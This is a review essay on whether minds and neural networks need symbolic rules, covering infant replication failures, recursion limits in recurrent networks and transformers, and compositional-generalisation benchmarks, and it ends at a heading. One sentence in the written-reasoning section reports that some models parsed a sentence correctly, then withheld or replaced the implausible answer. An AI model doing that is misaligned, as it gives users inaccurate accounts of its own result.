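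Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus tested more directly what a network needs to behave like the infants. Their first model, a recurrent network of spiking units, failed. It succeeded after they added a memory for the last five syllables and a component that checks whether the current syllable matches any of them. This supports the claim that networks need a way to compare syllables, but Dominey and Ramus built the comparison in by hand, so the model can't show whether infants learn it.

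Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum built a symbolic model to explain why an infant would choose the rule ABA when the rule "any three syllables" also fits every sentence. The model starts with a list of possible rules, treats them as equally likely, and assumes that each sentence is chosen at random from those a rule allows. With eight syllables, "the first and third are the same" allows 8 × 8 = 64 sentences, while "any three syllables" allows 512. Each ABA sentence is therefore eight times as likely under the narrower rule. After 16 such sentences, the narrower rule is 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, times as likely as the broader one. The neural networks provide no comparable explanation for choosing one generalisation over another. But Frank and Tenenbaum supply the model's rules, including the idea of sameness, so it doesn't explain how infants come to consider them.

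The models are hard to compare because their designers defined success differently, using measures such as prediction error, response speed or the number of presentations needed. Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin used a network that finds word boundaries. It found 80 per cent of the words in sentences with the unfamiliar pattern and 75 per cent in the others, and they argued that this difference would make the unfamiliar sentences stand out to an infant. Alhama and Zuidema conclude that most of the results show only that a model can tell two patterns apart, and that few show that it learned the rule. Likewise, looking longer at "wo fe fe" shows that an infant noticed a difference, but not that the infant expected "wo" as the third syllable. The networks also needed many passes through sentences that the infants heard for only two minutes.

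### The attempts to repeat it

Researchers tried versions of the task with tones, animal sounds, pictures and sign language, with mixed results. LouAnn Gerken reported in 2006 that nine-month-olds could learn the patterns but looked longer at the familiar pattern rather than the new one. She mentioned in a footnote that pilot tests with seven-month-olds had not reproduced the original result for AAB and ABB.

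In 2019, Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues combined the available evidence and found an average effect of 0.25 across 91 studies, as Visser and colleagues report. This was far below the original values, though the average rose to around 0.4 for speech and other meaningful material. Results varied widely between studies even after Rabagliati's team accounted for age and method. The team also saw signs that failed experiments had gone unpublished, which would make the average too high.

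In the closest replication, Geambașu and colleagues used the original recordings from the second experiment and the same head-turning method to test 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for an average of 6.52 seconds when the pattern was familiar and 6.60 seconds when it was new. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which statisticians regard as moderate evidence. Two laboratories had technical problems: one did not randomise the order of the test sentences for its 17 infants, and another lost the last three trials for ten infants. But no laboratory found a difference close to the original one.

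The replication could not match the original infants' language background. Those infants lived in the United States, and the synthesiser had produced English sounds. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the Dutch infants may have concentrated on the unfamiliar sounds and had too little of the two minutes left to notice the pattern.

ManyBabies 3 dealt with this problem by using new syllables. ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant study, and its members fixed the method and analysis before collecting data. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, whose families spoke 33 different main languages, and the final analysis included 650 of them. Visser and colleagues found no difference in looking time between familiar and new patterns, and their 95 per cent confidence interval excludes differences larger than about 3 per cent. In the original second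 experiment, infants had looked 31 per cent longer at the new pattern.

They also report that the data were about 30 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. This ratio depends on how large an effect researchers think possible beforehand, and this analysis treated every size as equally likely. The narrow confidence interval is therefore better evidence than the factor of 30.

Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking time made no detectable difference. Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect, and chance would produce one or two. One laboratory accidentally played the training sentences for four minutes instead of two, and its infants showed no learning either. The subgroup most like the original sample, English-learning seven-month-olds tested with the head-turning method, also showed no effect, but it contained only 19 infants.

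### Why the results might differ

The new syllables came from a human speaker and contained no sounds specific to English. The researchers made them equal in length, pitch and loudness, and chose them so that the A and B syllables in a sentence never shared a consonant or a vowel. In the 1999 recordings, "le" and "li" sounded nearly the same, so "le li le" was almost one syllable said three times. These changes should have made the pattern easier to hear.

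The infants in 1999 may have relied on the differences in length or intonation that the new study removed. Visser and colleagues think this unlikely, because other studies have reported rule learning with carefully matched syllables. They add that a rule that applies to any A and B should not depend on such details. Removing these differences is the right test of Marcus's interpretation, because even a real effect would be weak evidence for an algebraic rule if it depended on particular sounds.

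They conclude cautiously that rule learning in infants at least depends on context, and they accept that some unidentified feature of their materials could have hidden it. Other members of the project are looking for signs of learning in infants' pupils and brain activity, which could help because looking time is an indirect measure. If some infants prefer what is new and others what is familiar, the two preferences could cancel out. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would predict, so there is no sign that some groups of infants had opposite preferences, but infants within each group could still have differed.

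### What the infant result supported

The failed replications remove the main reason for thinking that seven-month-olds quickly extract algebraic rules from speech, and so weaken the argument that such rules must be available before much learning occurs. The models are also somewhat less useful, because their designers judged them by how well they reproduced an effect that may not exist, but they still show what different networks can learn.

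Marcus's analysis of training independence holds regardless of how infants perform. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that the replications do not favour networks over rules as an account of the mind. People learn to generalise at some point, and the infant studies now allow more time for that learning.

### Adults with a new puzzle

Nam and McClelland, in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, studied how adults learn a new rule. They recruited 271 people with no experience of Sudoku, a puzzle in which each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Participants had to fill in one marked cell by working out which digit could go nowhere else in its row or column. A tutorial explained the reasoning with a single example but never stated it as a general method. Participants then solved 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation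 after each mistake, and 64 test puzzles.

The practice puzzles were deliberately narrow. One person might always fill the same cell in the same row, with the answer coming from the same four digits. The test puzzles changed the digits, the cell's position, or whether the person had to use a row or a column.

Only 88 participants learned to solve the puzzles consistently during practice, and they did just as well with new digits. When they had to switch between rows and columns, they took about 25 per cent longer at first, but still got about 85 per cent right. Nam and McClelland estimate that 93 per cent of them were using a successful method by the tenth practice puzzle. The pattern of errors fitted sudden changes of strategy much better than gradual improvement.

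A neural network designed for Sudoku behaved differently. It used the same weights for every cell, and after training on the narrow set of puzzles it transferred almost perfectly to new positions but solved no puzzles with new digits. It also needed 300 different training puzzles to match the solvers. Nam and McClelland then made the digits share weights too. The new version handled unfamiliar digits and needed only 25 different puzzles, but it still took 40,000 presentations of them to train. Each network therefore generalised only where its design shared weights, much as Marcus would have predicted.

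The human results are harder to fit to either side. Two thirds of adults failed to learn this rule from a careful explanation, which is surprising if everyone has built-in machinery for rules. Success was also linked to education. None of the 40 participants who had studied neither algebra nor geometry in high school became solvers. When asked to explain their method, solvers usually gave a valid account, while people who had been guessing between the two most common digits rarely did. Nam and McClelland propose that people gradually learn to construct explicit rules from instructions and explanations, and that schooling teaches much of this skill.

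The link with education is only a correlation, and people who took more mathematics may already have been more motivated or better at reasoning. A defender of symbols can also reply that a person needs some machinery for variables to follow an explanation at all. The experiment also tested slow, conscious reasoning, where there was least disagreement. Marcus noted in 2001 that people clearly can use algebraic rules in deliberate reasoning, and that the dispute was about the rest of language and thought.

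### Hebrew roots, birdsong and quadrilaterals

Evidence from Hebrew concerns the more disputed kind of rule, which speakers apply without thinking. Hebrew builds most of its words around a root, usually three consonants. The last two consonants of a root are often identical, as in s-m-m, but the first two almost never are. The cognitive scientist Iris Berent found that Hebrew speakers reject invented words with roots like s-s-m. In 2002, she, Marcus and colleagues reported that speakers also reject such words when the repeated consonant is foreign to Hebrew, such as the English "th". No Hebrew words contain "th", so speakers can't have learned this from them.

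This is closer to free generalisation than the infant experiment, because the speakers judged a sound that their language lacks. However, "th" still resembles familiar consonants, and many Hebrew speakers know English. Brandon Prickett, Aaron Traylor and Joe Pater (2022), in *Learning Reduplication with a Neural Network that Lacks Explicit Variables*, argued that a network with no built-in variables can generalise repetition as widely as people have been shown to. Their network also reproduced all three of the 1999 infant experiments, though this is now less impressive than it seemed.

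Some animals can learn similar patterns, given enough training. Michelle Spierings and Carel ten Cate reported in 2016 that they had trained budgerigars and zebra finches to distinguish strings of sounds with the structures ABA and AAB. The budgerigars applied the distinction to new sounds, while the zebra finches relied on the positions in which they had heard particular sounds during training. Rule-like generalisation therefore doesn't require human language, and two species can learn the same examples in different ways, as people and networks did in Marcus's copying task.

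*Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, 2021) found a sharper contrast between species. People saw six four-sided shapes and had to pick the odd one out. The odd shape always had one corner moved by the same amount, but people found it much more easily when the other five were regular, such as squares, than when they were irregular. French preschoolers and adults in Namibia with little or no schooling showed the same effect. Baboons learned to find the odd one out, but regular shapes did not make it easier for them.

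An image-recognition network matched the baboons well. To match the people, the researchers needed a model that described each shape by discrete properties, such as whether it has right angles or parallel sides. They took this as evidence that humans represent shapes symbolically. But in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Declan Campbell, Sreejan Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that larger networks trained on far more data behaved more like people. The difference between humans and baboons still needs an explanation, but it no longer shows that a neural network can't have the human preference for regularity.

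### The wider case for a language of thought

In 2023, the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum and the cognitive scientist Nicolas Porot argued in *The Best Game in Town* that evidence for a language of thought had accumulated across psychology. They looked for a cluster of six properties:

- Representations have separate parts.
- The parts keep their identity when they change roles.
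- A representation can apply a property or relation to particular things, as a sentence does.
- There are equivalents of logical words such as "not" and "or".
- The representations can enter into many different inferences.
- Their content can be abstract, not tied to one sense.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues draw much of their evidence from outside language. In vision experiments, for example, people recognise a picture of an object faster if its name appeared earlier on the same moving shape. This suggests that the visual system attaches an abstract label to the shape, not just an image. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite experiments in which infants and animals seem to find a hidden object by ruling out the other places it could be. They accept that the mind also uses other kinds of representation, such as images.

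The argument draws on many kinds of experiment, so the failure of one does not refute it. But in all the infant studies it cites, it is hard to infer a logical step from where a baby looks or reaches, and the baby's success may have a simpler explanation.

Chalmers made a different objection in a published reply. He accepted that mental representations have structure but rejected the claim that the mind works by computing with symbols, and he argued that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues had defended only the first claim. His own network for passive sentences had already shown how a system can have structured representations without computing with symbols. If Chalmers is right, a connectionist can accept most of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' six properties.

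## Nested structure and recursion in networks, 1991 to 2026

Marcus's case for symbols concerns recursion, the nesting of structures inside others of the same kind, as well as rules. A *centre-embedded* sentence, which has one clause in the middle of another, is a hard test of it:

- The cat meowed.
- The cat that the dog chased meowed.
- The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed.

In "The cat the dog the boy saw chased meowed," the three subjects come first and their verbs follow in reverse order: the boy saw, the dog chased, the cat meowed. Halfway through, the reader has to keep track of three unfinished clauses. "He believes that she knows that it's raining" also has three clauses, but it is easy because each verb directly follows its subject.

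### Why unlimited nesting needs a growing memory

Computer scientists study the same pattern with brackets, which have no meaning that could help or mislead. With two types of bracket, "([])" is correctly nested and "([)]" is not, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open.

The standard way to check such strings uses a *stack*, a memory that gives access only to the item added last. As *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) describes the procedure, the machine puts each opening bracket on the stack. At each closing bracket, it takes the top item off and checks that the two are of the same type. For the string "([()])", the steps are:

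| Bracket read | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ( | add | ( |
| [ | add | ( [ |
| ( | add | ( [ ( |
| ) | remove "(", which matches | ( [ |
| ] | remove "[", which matches | ( |
| ) | remove "(", which matches | empty |

Every check succeeds and the stack ends up empty, so the string is valid. With "([)]", the machine reads ")" third, takes "[" off the stack and finds a mismatch.

The depth of a string is the largest number of brackets open at once, which is three here. After n opening brackets of two types, there are 2ⁿ possible stacks, and each needs a different series of closing brackets. The machine needs a different internal state for each stack, so it needs 8 states at depth three, 1,024 at depth ten and more than a million at depth twenty. Any machine with a fixed number of states will therefore have too few at some depth. If the depth never exceeds three, there are only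 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, and a small fixed memory is enough.

People rarely nest clauses deeply. The linguist Fred Karlsson reported in 2007 that multiple centre-embedding is rare in writing and practically absent from speech. Based on Karlsson's work, *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) suggests that a depth of three is enough to model the clauses of European languages. A device with a fixed memory could therefore handle almost every sentence that people produce, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the mind has a general procedure for nesting.

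### Elman's network for relative clauses

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, tested whether a network could learn nested clauses without a stack. His *simple recurrent network* predicts the next word from the current word and a copy of its 70 hidden units' activations from the previous step. That copy is its only memory of the sentence so far.

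Elman generated the sentences from a small grammar with a vocabulary of 23 items, each with its own input unit. Verbs agree with their subjects, and some need an object while others cannot take one. Relative clauses beginning with "who" can be nested, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". The input does not mark words as nouns, plurals or subjects.

When Elman gave the network the full range of sentences from the start, it failed to learn. It succeeded when he trained it in four phases, showing it a set of 10,000 sentences five times in each. The first set had only simple sentences, and in the next three, 25, 50 and then 75 per cent of the sentences had relative clauses. The network could therefore represent a solution, but it learned one only when training began with simple sentences.

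On new sentences, the network's predictions came close to the true probabilities of the possible next words. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" rather than with the nearer noun, "Mary". Although "chases" needs an object, the network didn't predict another noun, because "boys" already fills that role.

Elman looked for the source of this success in the hidden units. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. One direction tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. The hidden states for the new sentences "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" moved apart along this direction at the first word and stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase". They came together again after the main verb, when the information was no longer needed.

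Other directions in the network's state space recorded how deeply a clause was nested. A clause traced much the same path wherever it occurred, but each level of embedding shifted the path slightly. This encoding of depth became unreliable after about three levels, which did the most harm in centre-embedded sentences, where the network has to return to an earlier subject.

In *Language as a dynamical system*, Elman developed a general theory from such results. The *state space* of a network is the set of all patterns its hidden units can take. He proposed that mental representations are regions of this space, and that rules lie in the dynamics that make some movements between regions easy and others difficult. He accepted that language follows rules but denied that they are operations on symbols. In the 1991 paper he compared words to the numbers that open a combination lock. Each number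 moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it, but the open lock doesn't contain the numbers as parts.

### Marcus's objections and his own proposal

In *Structured Representations*, the fourth chapter of his book, Marcus raised two objections to this theory. The first was again training independence. With one unit per word, the network can't distinguish "the blicket that is on the dax" from "the dax that is on the blicket" if both nouns are new.

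Marcus's second objection was that a code for structures must give each structure a different pattern. In a graph Elman published, "John burns house", "Mary burns house" and "lion burns house" all end at nearly the same point. Marcus argued that the network groups sentences by what is likely to follow them, here a full stop, and so loses the information about who burned the house.

The graph shows only two directions, as Marcus acknowledged, and the sentences could differ along others. Elman had found that his networks often kept details that the task didn't require. But Marcus was right that predicting the next word in isolated sentences doesn't require a network to preserve such differences. Predicting longer texts does, since the next sentence may well depend on who burned the house. The objection is therefore much weaker against models trained on whole documents.

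Marcus also objected that ordinary networks store all their facts in the same weights. He trained one on facts about 16 people and then on one new fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network then predicted that 11 of the other 15 had won it too. McClelland and colleagues had shown in 1995 that a network can avoid such errors if it is trained on old facts along with new ones, but their demonstration repeated all 56 old facts each time it repeated a new one. Marcus did not believe that people learn this way.

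Marcus proposed instead that the brain has a large stock of empty templates, which he called *treelets*. Each treelet is a tree whose branching points are banks of registers. To store "box inside pot", the brain would write the code for "box" in the subject position of an empty treelet, the code for "inside" in the relation position and the code for "pot" in the object position. The code for "box" would be the same in every treelet.

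This scheme needs no new connections, and damage to one treelet destroys only one fact. The number of registers grows in proportion to the size of the structure, whereas tensor products multiply in size with each level of nesting. Marcus suggested that the brain could search all its treelets at once by sending out a signal that only treelets matching certain criteria respond to, but he did not specify how the brain would operate on their contents.

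Marcus also left open whether treelets can be any size. They might have a fixed size of, say, four levels, and the brain might store a long sentence as several linked treelets. In support, he cited a 1971 experiment by John Bransford and Jeffery Franks, in which people sometimes found new sentences more familiar than ones they had heard, because the new sentences combined several ideas that had appeared separately. But if treelets are that small, the mind Marcus describes doesn't store unlimited structures directly either, and needs some further process to link the pieces.

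### People fail at shallow depths too

Connectionists also argued that models of human language should not aim for unlimited recursion. Christiansen and Chater (1999), in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, trained a network on simple artificial languages with several kinds of nesting. Besides centre-embedding, these included *cross-dependencies*, in which the verbs come in the same order as their nouns, as in some Dutch sentences. Like people, the network did worse on both kinds than on sentences that add each new clause at the end, and the relative difficulty of the two also matched that for people. Christiansen and Chater concluded that human limits on recursion can be explained without assuming a mental grammar that allows unlimited recursion.

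Most linguists explain the same limits by separating *competence*, the grammar a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker can do with limited time and memory. A stack with room for only three items would also fail at depth four. So although the network's failures match human behaviour, they do not show that the grammar is absent.

The kind of failure may be more informative. Elman pointed out that "the planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded" is easier to understand than "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", although both have the same structure. Astronomers see planets and universities hire astronomers, so meaning helps to pair the nouns with the verbs. A limit on stack size alone would not produce this difference, so a symbolic theory has to add a role for meaning.

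### Agreement in language models

Researchers can use subject-verb agreement to test how models trained on real text handle nesting. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Researchers give a model "the keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", a test that guessing would pass half the time.

Tal Linzen and colleagues began this work in 2016 with an *LSTM*, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and forgets. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that the network was highly accurate but did worse as more nouns came between the subject and the verb. People show a similar decline.

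*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) explains how such networks track grammatical number across nested phrases. Switching off single units in an English LSTM with 1,300 units had already shown that only two carried number over long distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Other units also stored number, but each new noun overwrote it.

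This mechanism can track only one long-distance subject at a time. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store "boy" until "knows" and, in the meantime, "farmer" until "watches". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that it would get the outer verb right and the inner one wrong, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject. An LSTM trained on Italian behaved as predicted. When the two subjects differed in number, it usually made the inner verb agree with the outer subject, so it scored below chance on that verb.

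Sixty-one Italian students had to spot verbs with the wrong grammatical number in the same kinds of sentence. They also made more mistakes on the inner verb, but stayed above chance, if only marginally. Unlike the network's error, theirs was not systematic. This is a real difference, but it is thin evidence that people have a robust procedure for recursion.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test in English with four versions of GPT-2. The models made very few errors on the inner verb of sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are". Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", lowered their accuracy on that verb to below chance. The failure was narrower than the title suggests. It affected the inner verb in one arrangement, with a singular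 noun between two plural ones, and the models remained above chance on the outer verb.

Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison was unfair. People in such experiments get instructions, and the Italian students had also had 40 practice sentences before each session and feedback after every answer. GPT-2 had received only the start of each sentence. Lampinen tested two versions of another language model, Chinchilla, and put a few example sentences before each test item. Lappin reports that with two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the nested sentences, and eight examples improved both versions.

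Both versions were much larger than any GPT-2 model, so the examples may not account for the whole change. Still, the results contradict the claim that transformers can't do what people do on this task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that people may also need some experience with the task to do well on the hardest sentences.

Outperforming people on nested sentences doesn't show that language models process them as people do. Lappin cites an argument by Byung-Doh Oh and Linzen that the models do better partly because they have near-perfect access to everything earlier in the text, while human memory fades.

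### Questions about who did what

A model could get agreement right without working out who did what to whom. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models 9,720 questions about 360 centre-embedded sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences were plausible. In the other half, the researchers swapped the verbs, so that an elephant neighs or a mailman seats a waiter. A model that relies on grammar should do equally well on both.

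Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell steadily, from about 80 per cent with one nested clause to between 24 and 52 per cent with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two nested clauses. From three onwards, the models did better on plausible sentences, and by six the average gap was more than nine percentage points. The models apparently relied more on what usually happens in the world as the structure became harder to follow.

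The low scores overstate the problem with grammar, because some questions ask for more than parsing. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one question asks what events led to the dog's action. The expected answer is that the mailman startled the dog, which the sentence suggests but doesn't state. There is also no good human baseline. Only 24 volunteers took part, each with a single sentence of no more than four nested clauses, and plausibility helped them at some depths and hindered them at others. Elman's planet example suggests that people also use meaning in this way, so relying on it does not by itself show that a system lacks structure.

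### What a fixed network can represent

Like Pollack's fixed-size codes, a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and limited precision has a finite number of states, so no amount of training will let it handle brackets nested to unlimited depth. It can handle any particular depth if it has enough units.

The limit disappears if a unit's value can be infinitely precise, because a single number can then act as a stack. Let 1 stand for "(" and 2 for "[". To add a bracket, the network adds its digit to the current number and divides by ten. Reading "([(" gives 0.1, then 0.21, then 0.121. To remove a bracket, it multiplies by ten, which gives 1.21, reads off the 1 and keeps 0.21. Elman mentions Pollack's proof that networks with infinitely precise weights can compute anything a computer can. But each level in this scheme needs another decimal place, and an error of 0.001 in 0.121 is enough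 to corrupt the digit for the outermost bracket. Marcus cites an estimate that neurons are unlikely to distinguish more than ten values, which would leave room for very few levels.

Transformers have a different limit. Their memory grows with the input, since they keep vectors for all the earlier tokens, but they have a fixed number of layers and so can take only a fixed number of steps before each output. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a single-layer transformer needs wider vectors to check longer strings of brackets, even when there are only two types of bracket and they nest at most two deep. In the proof, two people each hold part of a string of N brackets and must decide together whether it is valid. In the worst case, they have to exchange at least N − 1 bits, and a single layer has to pass all of this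 information through vectors of limited size. Additional layers help, and *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* shows that transformers can process nesting of limited depth.

### Longer inputs than in training

Even if some setting of the weights solves the bracket problem, training on short strings may not produce it. Length and depth are separate difficulties, since "()()()()" is long but only one level deep.

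*On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) tested LSTMs and transformers on nested brackets. When the depth had a fixed limit, LSTMs handled strings much longer than those in training very well, and transformers did not, probably because transformers of the time used a separate code for each position and had not been trained on the codes for later positions. In another test, with training up to depth 15, both kinds of network gradually got worse as the brackets went deeper, though the transformers declined somewhat less. Neither result looks like the behavior of a stack, which would work equally well at any depth until it ran out of memory.

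Adding memory to recurrent networks can help. Lakretz and colleagues mention 2019 work by Mirac Suzgun and others in which networks with this addition learned the bracket languages. The designers supply the memory, so training only has to teach the network to use it.

A less drastic change addresses the way attention weakens over long inputs. Attention divides a fixed total among all the positions, so every extra position reduces the correct one's share. If the correct position gets 55 times as much weight as each of the others, it receives 86 per cent of the total among 10 positions, but only 5 per cent among 1,000. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* reports that small two-layer transformers trained on brackets of limited depth extended to longer strings better when the network rescaled its vectors after each processing step, instead of only before it.

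*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a theory of when transformers should handle inputs longer than their training examples. If one idealised transformer could do a task at every length, training on long enough examples should be sufficient. If none could, the theory predicts failures on longer inputs, though perhaps only at more than twice the training length. No such transformer can check brackets of two types nested to unlimited depth. Checking a string that opens N brackets and then closes N amounts to checking that one sequence is the mirror image of another, which takes more information than these transformers can combine at every length. The theory assumes an idealised way of choosing among the transformers that fit the training examples, so it can't predict exactly what an actual training run will produce.

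### Written steps as external memory

All these limits apply to a network that answers without writing out intermediate steps. A language model can write them out, and everything it writes becomes part of its next input. For "([()])", it could write the contents of the stack after each bracket, as in the last column of the table above. To produce each new line, it only has to add a bracket to the end of the previous line or check and remove the last one. The model runs through all its layers again for every token, so the number of steps is no longer fixed, and the text it has written stores the stack.

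A model that writes notes as it reasons extends its memory as people do with pencil and paper. It also resembles an ordinary computer, in which a processor of fixed size works on a memory that can grow. The notes consist of discrete tokens, so the model is using symbols in the ordinary sense, whatever its internal vectors are like.

Linguists distinguish competence from performance, but *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this distinction has no counterpart in language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle centre-embedding. This argument applies less well to models that can write out reasoning steps first than to those that answer immediately. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning modes of the Claude and Gemini models, and accuracy improved.

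External memory removes the limit on what a model can represent, but the model still has to learn to use the memory correctly. Writing out the whole stack for n nested pairs of brackets takes n² symbols, or 10,000 for a hundred pairs, and a mistake in any line spoils the lines after it. Researchers have tested this weakness with longer procedures such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Madhusudan and colleagues often found a different problem in the written reasoning they examined. Some models used the grammar to reach an implausible answer, then refused to give it or replaced it with a more sensible one.

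## Tests of recombining known parts, 2018 to 2026

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity relied mostly on thought experiments about sentences such as "John loves the girl". Thirty years later, researchers began testing neural networks on large sets of artificial sentences. These tests measure *compositional generalisation*, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each learned in other combinations.

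Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known test, SCAN. The learner has to translate commands into sequences of actions:

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

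A small grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands, and each command has exactly one correct output. Lake and Baroni tried many designs of recurrent network, in which one part reads the command and another writes the actions one at a time. The results depended on which commands they kept out of training:

| Commands kept for the test | Best network's accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8 |
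| Every combination that includes "turn left" | 90.3 |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| Every combination that includes "jump" | 1.2 |

The last result did the most to revive the dispute when the paper appeared at a machine learning conference in 2018. The networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the networks almost never could. Their internal codes for "run", "look" and "walk" were similar to each other, while the code for "jump" was unlike any of them. Similarly, the network in Marcus's simulation with a switch had used a digit many times, but never under the rule he tested.

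"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the output for commands such as "walk left", so the networks had already been trained to produce it. They still made strange mistakes, though. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

The "jump" test may be unfair, because nothing in training shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni acknowledged this and added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With eight of them, the network got 38.3 per cent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. So it could learn the pattern, but it needed many examples of something a rule would have given it immediately. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided the problem by testing new arrangements of words that the networks had already seen in combination, such as "jump around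 right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalised considerably more systematically but still did not learn the underlying rules.

Lake and Baroni also tested for the same weakness in ordinary language. They trained a small English-to-French network on the invented sentence "I am daxy" and then gave it eight new sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

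### COGS and CFQ

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020) tested a wider range in *COGS* by having networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an act of smiling by x₁.

The test covers 21 kinds of new sentence, with 1,000 examples of each. In 18 of them, a familiar word or name appears in a new place. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, and the network then has to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three kinds use new structures, such as clauses nested three to 12 levels deep after training on no more than two levels. Networks got 96 to 99 per cent right on sentences like those in training, but only 16 to 35 per cent on the new kinds.

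In CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), models must turn questions into database queries instead of formulas. *-CFQ* (2020) gives the example "Which art director of [Stepping Sisters 1932] was a parent of [Imre Sándorházi]?" A program generates the questions and records which rules it combined for each one. This let the designers keep the individual rules about equally common in training and testing while making the combinations as different as possible. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), which introduced CFQ, reports that differences in the combinations accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11 to 22 per cent.

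### What raised the scores

Some of the early failures came from the way researchers trained the networks. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a transformer's score on COGS from 35 to 81 per cent without adding any symbolic parts. Kim and Linzen had stopped training when the network no longer improved on familiar kinds of sentence. The network reached almost 100 per cent on familiar kinds very early, while its accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Longer training alone raised the score to 65 per cent. The original result also depended on the network's random starting point, and a different one could reduce the score to 2.5 per cent.

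To handle SCAN's longer outputs, Csordás and colleagues encoded the distance between two words instead of each word's absolute position. Their best network got all the longer outputs right after training on outputs of up to 26 actions, but only 20 per cent with the original limit of 22. The lower limit removes some combinations from training, and these make up 80 per cent of the test. The network could therefore cope with length but still had trouble with recombination. Accuracy on the hardest CFQ tests hardly improved, staying at about 20 per cent on average.

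The COGS average also combines results for word substitutions and new structures. A network that handles all 18 kinds of word substitution and none of the three new structures scores 18/21, or 86 per cent, so a score of 81 per cent doesn't show that a network can handle any new structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the word substitutions as filling fixed templates. A low score, however, may partly reflect the format of the answers. For example, COGS numbers each item by its word's position in the sentence, which has nothing to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that three such details greatly affect performance, and questions whether COGS measures what its designers intended.

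Adding training data also helps. Researchers can make new examples by swapping parts of existing ones, such as replacing "walk" with "jump". But then the researchers' program does the recombining, and the network only has to learn from the results.

Other researchers built more structure into their models. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results on SCAN from a network that handles grammar and word meaning separately. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system that gets 99.6 per cent of SCAN right after training on randomly generated grammars. However, it receives a specification of SCAN's grammar, while the networks of 2018 had to learn it from examples. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) warns that nobody has shown that the drastic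 design changes behind many near-perfect scores work beyond these tests.

### Scores of recent language models

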